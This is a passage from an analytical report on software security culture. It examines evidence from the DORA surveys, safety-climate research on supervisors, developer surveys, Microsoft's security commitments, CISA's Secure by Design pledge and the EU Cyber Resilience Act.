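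Rust is therefore evidence that security can help developers work faster. It is also a strict gate, since code that breaks its rules doesn't build. Developers can make exceptions by marking a block of code "unsafe", and about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, where reviewers can easily find it.

### Security as an enabler

Advocates of DevSecOps often argue that security should be an "enabler" and not a "blocker". The best-known supporting evidence comes from DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 1,350 professionals. Organisations with high-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times more likely to have above-average security practices than those with cultures focused on power or rules.

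This result depends on which security practices DORA counted. The link held for a list mostly about how a company builds its software, such as keeping builds separate and preserving the history of the code. It did not hold for a second list, which included security reviews of major features and security staff within development teams. DORA suggests that people tend to agree with statements like those on the second list whatever their company does. The first list may also partly measure general competence, as DORA acknowledges, because well-run engineering departments have good build systems for many reasons.

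DORA's other results show how much the enabler claim depends on tools. Security practices were associated with better software delivery in teams with continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every change, but DORA found no effect in teams without it. The share of respondents who reported above-average performance for their organisation followed the same pattern. It was 33% where both continuous integration and security practices were below average, about 45% where only one was above average, and 66% where both were.

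These are correlations in what people reported about their own workplaces. DORA examines more than a hundred possible relationships each year and warns that some will appear by chance. Google Cloud, which publishes the research, sells the kind of infrastructure that the report recommends. DORA also never compared companies that call security an enabler with companies that have the same tools and call it something else, so the survey is not evidence that the word itself improves results. A company that calls security an enabler probably also has fast tests, accurate scanners and security staff who answer questions, any of which could explain its better results.

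In the same survey, 56% of respondents agreed that their company's security processes slowed development. This was the lowest agreement with any of the security statements. The true share may be lower, because DORA had noticed that respondents tended to agree with some security questions.

### Gates and workarounds

The best evidence for gates is the change at Google, where developers ignored compiler warnings but had to deal with errors. GitHub (2023) also credits push protection with preventing 17,000 leaks of secrets in about 13 months and saving developers more than 95,000 hours of repair work, or between five and six hours per leak. GitHub sells the product, and some of those secrets might have been harmless or caught later. Still, push protection acts before the secret leaves the developer's machine, and a later warning cannot undo a leak.

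The evidence that gates provoke workarounds is mostly self-reported. An engineer quoted by DORA said of the company's security team, "I am like most engineers, I avoid them usually." Developers in other interviews complained of waiting, sometimes for hours, to learn whether a change had fixed a security problem. They wanted to run the same checks on their own computers first, but agreed that the pipeline check was necessary as a backstop. The study by Lopez and colleagues documents a case in which teams dropped code audits. None of this evidence shows how often developers bypass gates, or whether they would have behaved more safely without them.

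The gates with the better record check for something a machine can recognise almost with certainty and the developer can usually fix within minutes. Google found that reporting minor issues at build time frustrated developers. For example, a check for unreachable code could get in the way of someone who had temporarily disabled part of a program to find a bug. A gate on unapproved deletions would probably work well if it ran one quick test with a clear result. If it instead required a two-week review of every change that touched files, developers would have good reason to avoid touching files or to describe the change as something else.

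Socket, a company that sells software-security tools, records that GitHub's push protection, which blocks secrets, began as an option and later became the default, but that users can still bypass it or turn it off. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023) explains that companies can see how many secrets the feature blocked and how many secrets developers let through. A rising share of bypasses could mean that the alarms are often false or that deadlines are tight. Developers' stated reasons may help to tell these apart, although "false positive" is also the easiest reason to choose in a hurry.

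## Safety culture: what managers say and what they enforce

Developers can bypass most pipeline gates, and whether they do depends partly on how they expect their managers to react. If a team lead praises people for shipping on time and never asks about the list of bypasses, developers will learn that meeting the deadline matters more than passing the gate. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for more than 40 years, mostly in factories and hospitals, in research on safety climate.

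### How employees work out the real priority

Much of the theory comes from Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist at the Technion in Israel, who published an early paper on the subject in 1980. According to Zohar, employees try to work out which behaviour their managers will reward. The official policy doesn't help them much, because nearly every company says that safety comes first. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes companies that adopt a safety policy to satisfy outsiders while keeping it from affecting daily production. The paper distinguishes the priorities a company states from those its managers act on.

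Employees learn which priorities managers enforce mainly when safety conflicts with speed or cost. If a product manager hears two weeks before a launch that the confirmation step needs three more days of work, they can move the launch, drop another feature or drop the step, and the team will remember the choice. Approving the step when there is time to spare reveals little, since a manager who cared only about speed might do the same.

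How supervisors usually handle such conflicts does predict what their workers think about safety. In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, Zohar and Luria (2004) found that groups had a better safety climate when their supervisors usually put safety first. In *Multilevel model of safety climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found that a company's climate affected safety behaviour only through the climate in each worker's own group. Groups in the same company differed because supervisors had discretion over how to apply company procedures. In a software company, a chief executive's statement about safety would therefore reach developers mainly through their own engineering managers.

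Managers convey much of this information in ordinary conversation. In slides on the method, Zohar (2014) lists "Take a break if you're tired" as a message about safety and "This job must be completed on time" as a message about speed. Zohar and Polachek recommend that supervisors combine the two by discussing the safety rule that applies to the job at hand. A general reminder to be careful at the end of a talk about deadlines keeps safety separate from the work. A product manager could say, "For Friday, the tidy-up feature needs the confirmation step, so leave out the new icons." This presents the step as part of the product, as a quality framing does, but also makes clear what the team will drop to meet the deadline, as a constraint framing does.

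### Following rules and raising problems

Researchers divide safe behaviour into compliance and participation. Safety compliance means following the rules, for example by using the correct procedures and equipment. Safety participation is voluntary, and *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) gives the examples of helping colleagues to solve safety problems, choosing to attend safety meetings and suggesting improvements. For example, a developer complies by building the confirmation step and participates by telling the safety team that users click "yes" without reading it.

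Framing safety requirements as constraints mostly means asking teams to comply. A rule cannot require developers to report a danger its writer did not foresee, so a team that only complies will miss new hazards. Compliance and reporting usually go together, however. In the factory they studied, Zohar and Polachek found the two so closely correlated (above 0.8) that they combined them into one score.

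Participation also makes safety harder to measure. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a study of hospital nurses by Leroy and colleagues (2012). Teams whose members felt safe to speak up reported more treatment errors than other teams. Among the teams that felt safe, those that also gave safety a high priority reported far fewer errors. Where nurses did not feel safe to speak up, the number of reports was the same whatever priority the team gave to safety. A product team that reports no problems with file deletion may therefore have a safe product, or its members may not want to tell their manager about problems.

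### What goes with a good safety climate

In *How is safety climate formed?*, He, Wang and Payne (2019) pooled 136 studies and calculated how strongly each of 38 factors correlated with employees' views of the safety climate. The selected correlations below allow for measurement error.

| Factor | Correlation with safety climate | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Good relationship between employee and supervisor | 0.73 | 7 |
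| Transactional leadership (monitoring, rewarding and correcting) | 0.67 | 6 |
| Colleagues' attitudes to safety | 0.55 | 4 |
| Transformational leadership (inspiring people and setting an example) | 0.44 | 22 |
| Control over one's own work | 0.44 | 4 |
| Conscientious personality | 0.23 | 6 |
| Job demands | −0.23 | 30 |

Safety climate was more closely linked to transactional leadership, which monitors and rewards (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.81), than to leadership that inspires (0.37 to 0.51). This fits Zohar's view that people attend to what managers enforce. But part of the link probably comes from similar items in the questionnaires. Those on transactional leadership include items on whether the boss watches for mistakes, and a common climate questionnaire includes one on whether the supervisor "frequently checks to see if we are all obeying the safety rules". People who agree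 with one will naturally agree with the other.

Heavy demands had a weaker link with safety climate than most forms of leadership did, and outside health care the correlation was only −0.14. Deadline pressure may therefore do less damage than a manager's response to it, but most of the studies measured everything at the same time, and He and colleagues warn that their results do not establish causes. A worker who likes the boss may rate both the boss and the safety climate highly, and a supervisor may find it easier to get on with workers who already take care.

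The link between safety climate and injuries is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report that five earlier meta-analyses, the largest with 203 samples, found that a better climate predicts fewer accidents and injuries. But Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, noted that many studies had counted injuries from before the survey. These studies may show that an accident makes workers think worse of their employer's safety. When Beus and colleagues separated the two directions, injuries predicted a group's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries.

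An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found the opposite. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.33 with injuries counted after the survey and −0.22 with injuries counted before it. Beus and colleagues object that Clarke mixed individual opinions with group averages. Even the larger correlation would mean that climate accounts for only about 11% of the differences in injuries. Injury records are also incomplete. A US government audit suggested that workers do not report up to two-thirds of injuries, partly for fear of punishment or of losing a bonus. If people report more freely where the climate is good, the records will make climate look less protective than it is.

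In the analysis by Beus and colleagues, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the parts of safety climate. No equivalent body of evidence links software developers' views of their managers to the number of users who lose files.

### Demands that feel like obstacles

Some psychologists distinguish challenge stressors, which are demands that people see as a chance to achieve something, from hindrance stressors, which seem only to get in the way. A hard but interesting project is usually a challenge, while red tape and contradictory instructions are hindrances. A safety team might therefore hope that developers will work more safely if it presents a requirement as an engineering challenge.

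*The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), a meta-analysis, found that people who faced more hindrances complied less with safety rules, participated less in safety activities and had more injuries and near misses. Differences in safe behaviour fully accounted for the link between hindrances and injuries. Its hypothesis was that challenges would improve safety, but they had almost no link with compliance or injuries, and were associated with slightly less participation and slightly more near misses. A demanding project may leave people little time to raise problems, even if everyone enjoys the work.

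These studies examined stress from the job as a whole, not whether workers saw the safety rules themselves as obstacles. They also did not test the effect of relabeling a hindrance as a challenge. Still, they give a safety team reason to remove real obstacles, such as a two-week review or a test that fails at random, before it works on how it presents its requirements.

*Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of safety rules. In one, experts write rules in advance as limits on what workers may do, and a violation is an error to suppress. In the other, rules are a resource that skilled workers adapt to situations the writers could not foresee. Hale and Borys draw on both views and recommend that organisations involve the people who must follow a rule in writing it, then keep revising it as exceptions arise. For the confirmation step, this would mean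 using waiver requests to revise the rule. If ten teams ask for a waiver because their product deletes only temporary files, the rule probably needs an exception for temporary files.

Safety rules also accumulate, and Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. They trace it to duplication, rules applied to tasks that don't need them, and instructions more detailed than the task requires. A developer who fills in the same risk form for a new font and a new deletion tool will probably stop thinking about the answers. The paper does not measure how much clutter reduces safety, but it suggests that a team adding a requirement should look for one to remove.

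### An experiment with supervisors' conversations

Zohar and Polachek ran the strongest test of whether managers' behaviour changes safety climate. They studied 364 workers in 26 teams at a plant that made steel and aluminium sections for large structures. They randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. One supervisor refused because of upcoming retirement, so the researchers swapped that team with a randomly chosen control team.

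Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked them to rate how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor the last time they talked. A graduate student with about an hour's training then showed each supervisor in the feedback group a chart of the team's answers, in a private meeting of 30 to 45 minutes. The student explained the chart but gave no advice, and the supervisor chose a target for each of the three topics. They repeated the process six weeks later.

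| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in conversations (1 to 3) | 1.84, 2.78 | 1.68, 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in conversations (1 to 3) | 2.27, 1.41 | 2.38, 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers rated their own (1 to 5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 |
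| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 |

The conversations had already changed by the second round of calls, after a single meeting. Six to eight weeks after the programme ended, safety climate had risen by about half a point more in the feedback group than in the control group. Self-rated behaviour improved in both groups, but by only about 0.2 points more in the feedback group. The audit results are the most convincing because two outside consultants scored the teams without knowing which had received feedback.

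Supervisors in the experiment learned how they came across, and they responded by giving more weight to safety and less to speed. They may also have changed what they tolerated on the shop floor, but the researchers did not observe this directly. The experiment did not vary the wording of any requirement, and the company did not introduce new rules or penalties. The results suggest that a manager's daily emphasis can matter even when the written rules stay the same.

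Supervisors talked less about speed and workers felt less pressure, but Zohar and Polachek did not measure the plant's output, so managers of product teams cannot tell from the study whether the change slowed production. The researchers planned to return a year later but could not because the company changed owners. Some supervisors may have kept talking about safety because they knew researchers would call their workers again. The published average for teamwork messages in the feedback group starts at 0.77 on a scale whose lowest value is 1, so either the table or the description of the scale is wrong.

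### How well other interventions have worked

Most research on changing safety culture is weaker than this. Beckel and colleagues reviewed published interventions and found that many studies had no control group or objective outcome measure, didn't randomise participants, used small samples, lost participants or stopped too soon to detect lasting change. Successful programmes are also more likely to be published. Beckel and colleagues describe Zohar and Polachek's study as quasi-experimental, but its supervisors were assigned at random, so the evidence on conversations is a little better than their review implies.

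Zohar (2002) gave supervisors weekly feedback on how many of their conversations with workers concerned safety, while higher managers kept telling them that safety was a priority. Over eight weeks, the share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. The share of workers who wore earplugs rose from 25% to 73%, and both changes lasted at least five months. Injuries fell in this group and rose in the control group. Because supervisors received the feedback and the pressure from above at the same time, the study cannot separate their effects.

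Kines and colleagues (2010) coached construction foremen in a similar way. The foremen talked more about safety, their sites became safer, and they did not talk less about production. That should reassure managers who fear that safety takes time away from production, though how much foremen talk about production is a poor measure of output.

Training alone did less. Schwatka and colleagues (2019) tested a 2.5-hour safety leadership course for construction supervisors. The supervisors understood more afterwards and intended to do more, but their workers' reports did not change measurably. In a study by Mullen and Kelloway (2009), workers whose managers had taken a safety leadership course rated the climate higher than those whose managers had taken no course, but not significantly higher than those whose managers had taken a general leadership course. These results match Bisbey and colleagues'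 finding that training changes knowledge more than it changes what happens at work.

A safety programme can also backfire if workers doubt the motive. Pousette and Törner (2016) taught staff at three of six Swedish construction sites to hold structured meetings before each job. Safety climate worsened at those sites and improved at the other three. The researchers suspect that workers saw the meetings as a way to make them work more efficiently. Two of the three sites had also recently had layoffs and changes of management, which alone could explain the decline. Still, a product team could react the same way to a "quality" programme that arrives just after job cuts.

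Management's support made the difference in several other cases. Nielsen and colleagues (2006) introduced the same accident-reporting scheme at two industrial plants, and only the plant with strongly committed leaders improved. At Union Pacific, a US railway, workers observed one another and gave feedback without blame, and managers helped them fix the causes of risky behaviour. Derailments and other incidents fell by 81%. A similar programme at another railway, Amtrak, failed after its organisers left supervisors and managers off the steering committee, but it also had no measurable goals and little participation.

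Beckel and colleagues found no interventions for two of the ten traits, a questioning attitude and systematic decision-making. These are the traits that matter most when a company decides whether to launch a product. The evidence comes mainly from daily work on factory floors, building sites and hospital wards, where supervisors see their workers constantly and the workers themselves may get hurt. No one has repeated Zohar and Polachek's experiment with engineering managers.

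### Security culture among software developers

The nearest evidence from software is a survey by Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, of 863 people who write code for organisations, mostly recruited through developer communities on social media. They scored each workplace on how many of twelve common security practices it used. They also measured how supportive the environment was, using questions about aspects of culture such as the team's priorities, the employer's support and the time available for security.

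The measure of support correlated at 0.63 with the number of practices, and more weakly with developers' knowledge of security (0.36), interest in it (0.28) and enjoyment of it (0.18). Company size had no significant link with any of these three attitudes. Within the measure of support, the question about how highly the team prioritised security was the most closely tied to the rest, and the question about whether people had ever said there was a security culture was less closely tied. Zohar's account would predict this, although a question about what people have heard is a rough measure of official slogans.

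The correlation of 0.63 may overstate the link between culture and practices. One person answered both sets of questions, and having security tools or time for security work may raise both scores. Culture may lead to good practices, but installing tools for an audit may also make a company seem more supportive. Ryan and colleagues found that some workplaces with many practices still appeared to have a poor culture.

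Ninety-six per cent of the developers surveyed said they would be somewhat or very likely to raise a security concern about their project. Of those who said whom they would tell, 79% chose a manager, 59% a team member and 45% an internal security group. A safety team that wants to hear about problems therefore depends on managers to pass them on. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and people who answer a survey about security may be more willing than most to raise concerns.

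Even a breach often fails to make security a lasting priority. About 30% of the respondents had experienced a breach in code they had written, and a similar share reported one at their workplace. In almost half of the cases in each group, security received no more attention afterwards or received it only for a short time. One developer "wasn't allowed to take the time to prioritise" security after a breach. Another was asked whether the organisation had improved, and the answer became the paper's title. In terms of Zohar's account, these developers saw their managers make a choice that conflicted with the policy.

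### Microsoft's promise to put security first

Microsoft has twice stated the priority unusually clearly. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they must choose security. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported on an intrusion in which hackers linked to China had read the email of senior US officials. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. A month later the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "Do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if this delayed new features.

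The 2024 promise came with changes to what the company rewards. Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual part of their bonuses would depend on it. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review. In September 2024 it said it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on its security programme. On Zohar's account, such measures should persuade employees more than the memo did, provided that their own managers apply them. Executive pay was a mixed signal. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received about half of what was due, but his total pay for that year rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

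Results are harder to judge. Microsoft's progress reports mostly list the protections it has installed, not how many customers were harmed. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, that an earlier update had only partly fixed. One incident is weak evidence about a company of that size, whose products attackers target constantly, and nobody knows how many others the programme prevented.

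In May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves searchable pictures of the user's screen. Security researchers showed that malicious software could easily read the stored data. Microsoft then made the feature optional, strengthened its protection and withdrew it from the June launch of the computers it was meant to help sell. The delay put security ahead of a prominent feature, as the memo required, but no one inside the company had stopped the feature before it was announced.

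## The secure-by-design campaign and the claim that security is quality

Nadella could change what Microsoft rewarded because he ran the company. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wanted software makers to put security first but had no such power over them. In April 2023 it started a campaign called Secure by Design to persuade them that a security flaw is a fault in the product, not just bad luck for the customer. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, gave the message its best-known form in a speech at a security conference: "We don't have a cybersecurity problem, we have a software quality problem" (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime'*).

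The secure-by-design campaign presented security as part of quality to hundreds of companies at once. It also asked them to make public promises and brought their engineers together every month, so none of its results can be attributed to the framing alone.

### Treating flaws as manufacturing defects

In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, Lord, Cable and Zabierek, who all helped run the campaign, explain the reasoning behind it. A software maker first groups its flaws by the type of coding error that caused them. Someone who fixes SQL injection flaws one at a time may see them as separate accidents, but counting flaws by type shows that the same mistake keeps recurring.

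The maker then looks for the cause in the way it produces software. Aviation investigators similarly examine training, maintenance and cockpit design as well as the pilot's last actions. Lord and colleagues borrow Google's view that a product's security depends on the tools and practices a company gives its developers. If so, a recurring flaw is not the individual developer's fault, and more training may be the wrong remedy.

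Finally, the maker changes its tools so that developers can no longer easily make the error, and checks over time whether that type of flaw becomes rarer. Google's database function, which rejects unsafe input, is one such remedy. One customer might report that the file-deletion assistant wiped a home directory, and another that it emptied a shared drive. The team could fix each fault separately, or it could recognise both as unapproved deletions and route every deletion through a function that requires approval.

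Lord and colleagues also make a business case for prevention. It is likely to be cheaper in the long run because repairs interrupt developers at unpredictable times. It also leaves customers with fewer urgent updates to install and forces attackers to find harder ways in.

As evidence that the industry has not done this, Easterly, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, cites two lists from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. In 2007 MITRE named 13 "unforgivable" flaws, and ten of them were still among its 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024. This shows that well-understood flaws remain common compared with others, but not that there has been no progress, because the list always has 25 entries and a flaw can keep its place while all of them become rarer. Better figures would need more complete records, as Lord and colleagues complain that many public reports of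 flaws do not state the type of coding error.

Calling a security flaw a defect takes it out of the feature queue. The word also acts somewhat like a constraint, since few companies would openly defend selling a product they know is defective. But teams routinely release software with known minor defects, and the campaign had no rule about which defects should stop a release.

### What the companies promised

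In May 2024 CISA invited makers of business software to promise progress on seven goals within a year. Its *Secure by Design Pledge* lists suitable changes and acceptable kinds of evidence of progress. The table gives one example of each.

| Goal | Example of a change | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | Turn it on by default | Share of users who have it, over time |
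| Default passwords | Give each copy of the product its own starting password | Number of products that still share one |
| Types of flaw | Use tools that rule out SQL injection | A plan for moving to memory-safe languages |
| Security updates | Install them automatically | Share of users on each version |
| Reports from outsiders | Promise not to sue people who test the product in good faith | The published policy |
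| Public records of flaws | State the type of coding error every time | Complete records |
| Evidence of break-ins | Include activity logs in the basic product | A policy on how long logs are kept |

The pledge commits companies to little. They promise a good-faith effort and decide for themselves how to meet each goal, including which type of flaw to work on. Companies that make progress should publish an account of it, but CISA only encourages those that make none to tell it what they tried. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks what companies report. Some of the accepted evidence, such as a plan to change programming languages, does not show that any product has changed.

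The third goal is also hard to judge from outside. CISA warns that a company working on a type of flaw may at first publish more reports of it, because it is looking harder. That is reasonable, but it means that for a while neither a rise nor a fall in reported flaws would count against a signatory.

The loose terms were partly deliberate. Jack Cable, who helped run the pledge, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the goals had to be ambitious but also ones companies "felt comfortable committing to". A stricter voluntary pledge will probably attract fewer signatures, and the companies most in need of change will be the first to decline to sign.

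Companies also seem to want freedom when they choose a secure development framework, a set of practices for building secure software. *Have heard of it* reports a survey of 37 software practitioners and interviews with eight. Organisations knew about the published frameworks but mostly used custom ones, which were more flexible and fitted their way of working better. With 37 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points, so the study cannot show how common this is. The custom frameworks may be sensible adaptations, or they may leave out the expensive parts, and it is hard to tell which from practitioners' own accounts.

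### Signatures and measured change

Sixty-eight companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge on 8 May 2024, and 248 had signed about six months later. By June 2026 the number was 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

Far fewer companies published results. Six months in, Cable knew of "maybe 15 or so" reports with concrete, measurable progress, equal to about 6% of the number of signatories. In early 2025 Chris Hughes, who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber and had recently finished a fellowship at CISA, counted 283 signatories, of which about 21 (7.5%) had published any update. Three-quarters of those 21 were security companies, which profit when customers worry about security.

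Both counts date from before the first signatories' year was up, so the final share was probably higher. A company can also improve its product without writing about it. But public reports were the only check built into the pledge. Cable said that CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because customers could see that they had published nothing.

Some signatories did describe real changes. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, five large companies gave their own accounts.

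| Company | Reported change | Already in place before the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Required multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts; nearly 700,000 customers enrolled for the first time after April 2024 | "Well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed |
| Fortinet | Turned on automatic updates for entry-level devices; required multi-factor authentication for its cloud services | No default passwords; a policy for outside reports; complete records of flaws |
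| Microsoft | Required multi-factor authentication for several cloud services; published critical cloud flaws | Type of coding error in its records of other flaws |
| Okta | Completed three of the seven goals; logged more security events | 91% of administrators used multi-factor authentication (date not given) |
| Sophos | Met the core requirements of all seven goals | Multi-factor authentication for all users |

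The last column makes it hard to say what the pledge achieved. Companies already close to the goals risked the least by signing, so signatories would probably have improved faster than other companies even without a pledge. Microsoft had also started its own security programme before the pledge existed. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024, but these figures do not allow that comparison.

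The best sign of an effect is that Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told a reporter the company had found gaps in its default settings while preparing its commitment and intended to close them. A promise can lead a company to look at its product more carefully, much as a request to look for security flaws helped the code reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. But Bradbury's remark is one executive's account of a plan the company had not yet carried out.

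The table also shows that Amazon, Fortinet and Microsoft all made multi-factor authentication compulsory for their own customers, although the campaign they had joined relied on persuasion.

CISA planned to ask an independent organisation to judge companies' progress. It also wanted to tighten the pledge in its second year by requiring signatories to give up some practices it considered dangerous. The programme's leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 during large cuts to the agency, leaving the future of the initiative "in limbo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The acting director, Bridget Bean, replied that the agency's approaches would evolve but its commitment to the principles was steadfast, as ExecutiveGov's *2 CISA Senior Advisers Stepping Down* reports. CISA was still recovering from the loss of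 staff when it published a new strategic plan in October 2026, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*.

The pledge has gained signatures since its founders left, but collecting signatures takes less staff than any other part of the campaign. Bright Defense suggests that software buyers use the list of signatories to question suppliers. Buyers can learn little about a product from the list, though, because CISA doesn't verify whether signatories keep their commitments.

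In November 2026 the two former leaders announced a non-profit organisation in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026). They plan to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise the public's expectations. They write that AI tools are now exposing flaws that have been in products for years and are of the same types that topped the lists 20 years ago. They also argue that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety, which suggests that a better argument alone will not be enough to persuade software makers.

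### Whether secure software pays

The campaign's business case assumes that makers lose money when they sell insecure products, but most of the loss often falls on others. Suppose that removing a type of flaw costs a maker $3 million, and leaving it in carries a 20% chance of a break-in that costs the maker $5 million and its customers $40 million. The maker's expected loss from a break-in is $1 million, so it saves an expected $2 million by leaving the flaw in, while its customers face an expected loss of $8 million.

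If customers could see the flaw, they would pay up to $8 million more for a safe version, and the maker would gladly sell it. But they usually can't see it, so a competitor who skips the work can offer a similar-looking product for less. An appeal to quality can still succeed if the maker has underestimated its own losses, or if prevention also speeds up development, as Rust seems to have done for Android. Otherwise, the maker's financial incentives have to change. If the law made the maker pay a share *s* of its customers' losses, prevention would be worthwhile for the maker when 0.2 × (5 + 40*s*) > 3, meaning *s* is above 25%.

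CISA asked its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, to study these incentives. The committee's *Secure By Design* (2024) found that beliefs its own members had long held often lacked empirical evidence, including the belief that customers abandon makers of insecure products. The US retailer Target lost 40 million credit and debit card records to attackers in 2013 and was still one of the country's top ten retailers 11 years later. SolarWinds, whose infected updates reached nearly 18,000 organisations in 2020, reported more than 300,000 customers both at the time and four years later.

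These examples show that companies can survive a serious failure, but the committee picked well-known survivors and did not estimate how much they would have earned without the failure. It recommended a three-to-five-year study of that question. Hughes adds Fortinet, which signed the pledge, suffered several widely reported security incidents in 2024 and was still the best-performing public cybersecurity company that year. This example is also only suggestive, because a share price reflects many things besides security and attackers choose popular products.

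The other belief was that early repairs save money. Software companies often claim that fixing a fault during design is 100 times cheaper than fixing it after the product is built. The committee traced one version of this claim to an "IBM Systems Science Institute", apparently an internal IBM programme that has not existed since the 1980s. Another version, from 1988, gives no clear basis for its cost figures. The committee noted that most people still accept that early repairs save money, and that the open question is how much to invest in them. It suggested that if further studies find no measurable financial effect, CISA might stop making the financial argument.

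That would remove one of the main arguments for the quality framing as CISA used it. The framing could still be justified on other grounds, because a company may care about its customers or take pride in its work. But a safety team should be careful about promising managers that a control will pay for itself unless the team has figures from its own company.

### What moves executives

For the doctoral thesis *Secure coding in organisations*, Ita Ryan (2024) interviewed 21 developers, managers and consultants and asked what would persuade senior executives to care about secure code. The interview chapter takes its title, "Money. Or Jail Time.", from one of their answers. Ryan also led the survey of developers on security practices and culture.

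Executives often assume that security is already there. One architect compared it to the toilets in a new office building, which nobody discusses because everyone expects them. Another interviewee said the biggest problem is that "nothing actually crashes when it's broken". This complicates the comparison with ordinary quality, because a slow or confusing product annoys users every day and managers hear their complaints, while an insecure one can work perfectly until someone attacks it.

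The interviewees thought that executives responded to clients' expectations, breaches at other companies, a better understanding of the risk, and legal or industry standards. All of them agreed that standards and laws make executives more likely to pay for security. A manager who assessed companies before takeovers had found the best security where regulators demanded it. Breaches inside a company led to more spending on detecting intruders and protecting networks, but not on writing better code.

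When developers described their own motives, those who already cared about security often equated it with quality or said they just wanted to do a good job. The claim that security is quality may therefore appeal most to developers who need little persuading, while the executives who control their time respond to clients, costs and the law. A safety team might reasonably use one argument with engineers and another with the people who set the budget.

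Rules also had drawbacks. Interviewees described box-ticking, such as development teams that contacted security staff late just to complete a form. One interviewee found it "too easy to write bad code that ticked all the boxes". Another said that executives had bought automatic checks without hiring anyone to explain the results, so small teams were overwhelmed by reports they did not understand. Yet a compulsory audit taught one developer how to store passwords properly, because the auditor was willing to answer questions. Another pointed out that a compliance rule gives developers a good argument when they ask managers for time.

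Even legal pressure can fade. The takeover specialist said that companies short of money cut security soon after they cut training and research, and that they start to fear regulators less once they are no longer viable. Another interviewee doubted that penalties for executives would work, since a rich executive can resign.

Ryan's evidence about executives is mostly second-hand. Only three of the 21 interviewees were senior managers, and two were management consultants. Thirteen had volunteered after a survey on secure coding and the other eight were contacts of the researchers, so the group may be keener on security regulation than the industry as a whole. Nobody measured whether the regulated companies wrote safer code. But the thesis's findings are consistent with the experiment on German website owners, in which messages about the law led more people to act than messages about visitors'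 privacy.

### The same demands as law

Easterly did not think the pledge was enough. In the speech that contained the line about quality, she backed legislation to create a "liability regime" for software. Hughes, writing after a change of government, thought stricter US regulation unlikely. He also gave a reason to distrust unchecked promises. US defence contractors had long vouched for their own compliance with a security standard, but breaches exposed so many false claims that the Department of Defense created a certification scheme.

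The European Union chose law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, makes security a condition of selling a product in the EU.

| | CISA's pledge | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that choose to sign | Every maker that sells covered products in the EU |
| Products | Business software, including online services | Connected hardware and software; most stand-alone online services fall outside |
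| Known flaws | Work towards reducing at least one type | No product may go on sale with known flaws that attackers can exploit |
| Default settings | Encouraged to make them secure | Must be secure, with limited exceptions |
| Proof | The company's own public account | Technical documents and a formal assessment, which most makers may do themselves |
| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

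The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Under the timetable in the adopted law, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties, including those on known flaws and default settings, apply from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to say whether the law makes products safer.

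When the results arrive, they will not settle which framing works better, because the Act and the pledge also differ in their requirements, penalties and the products they cover. Default passwords present the same problem. British law bans them in smart devices, while the pledge asks makers of business software to reduce them, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* points out. Smart speakers and business software have different makers and buyers, so a difference in results could have many causes.

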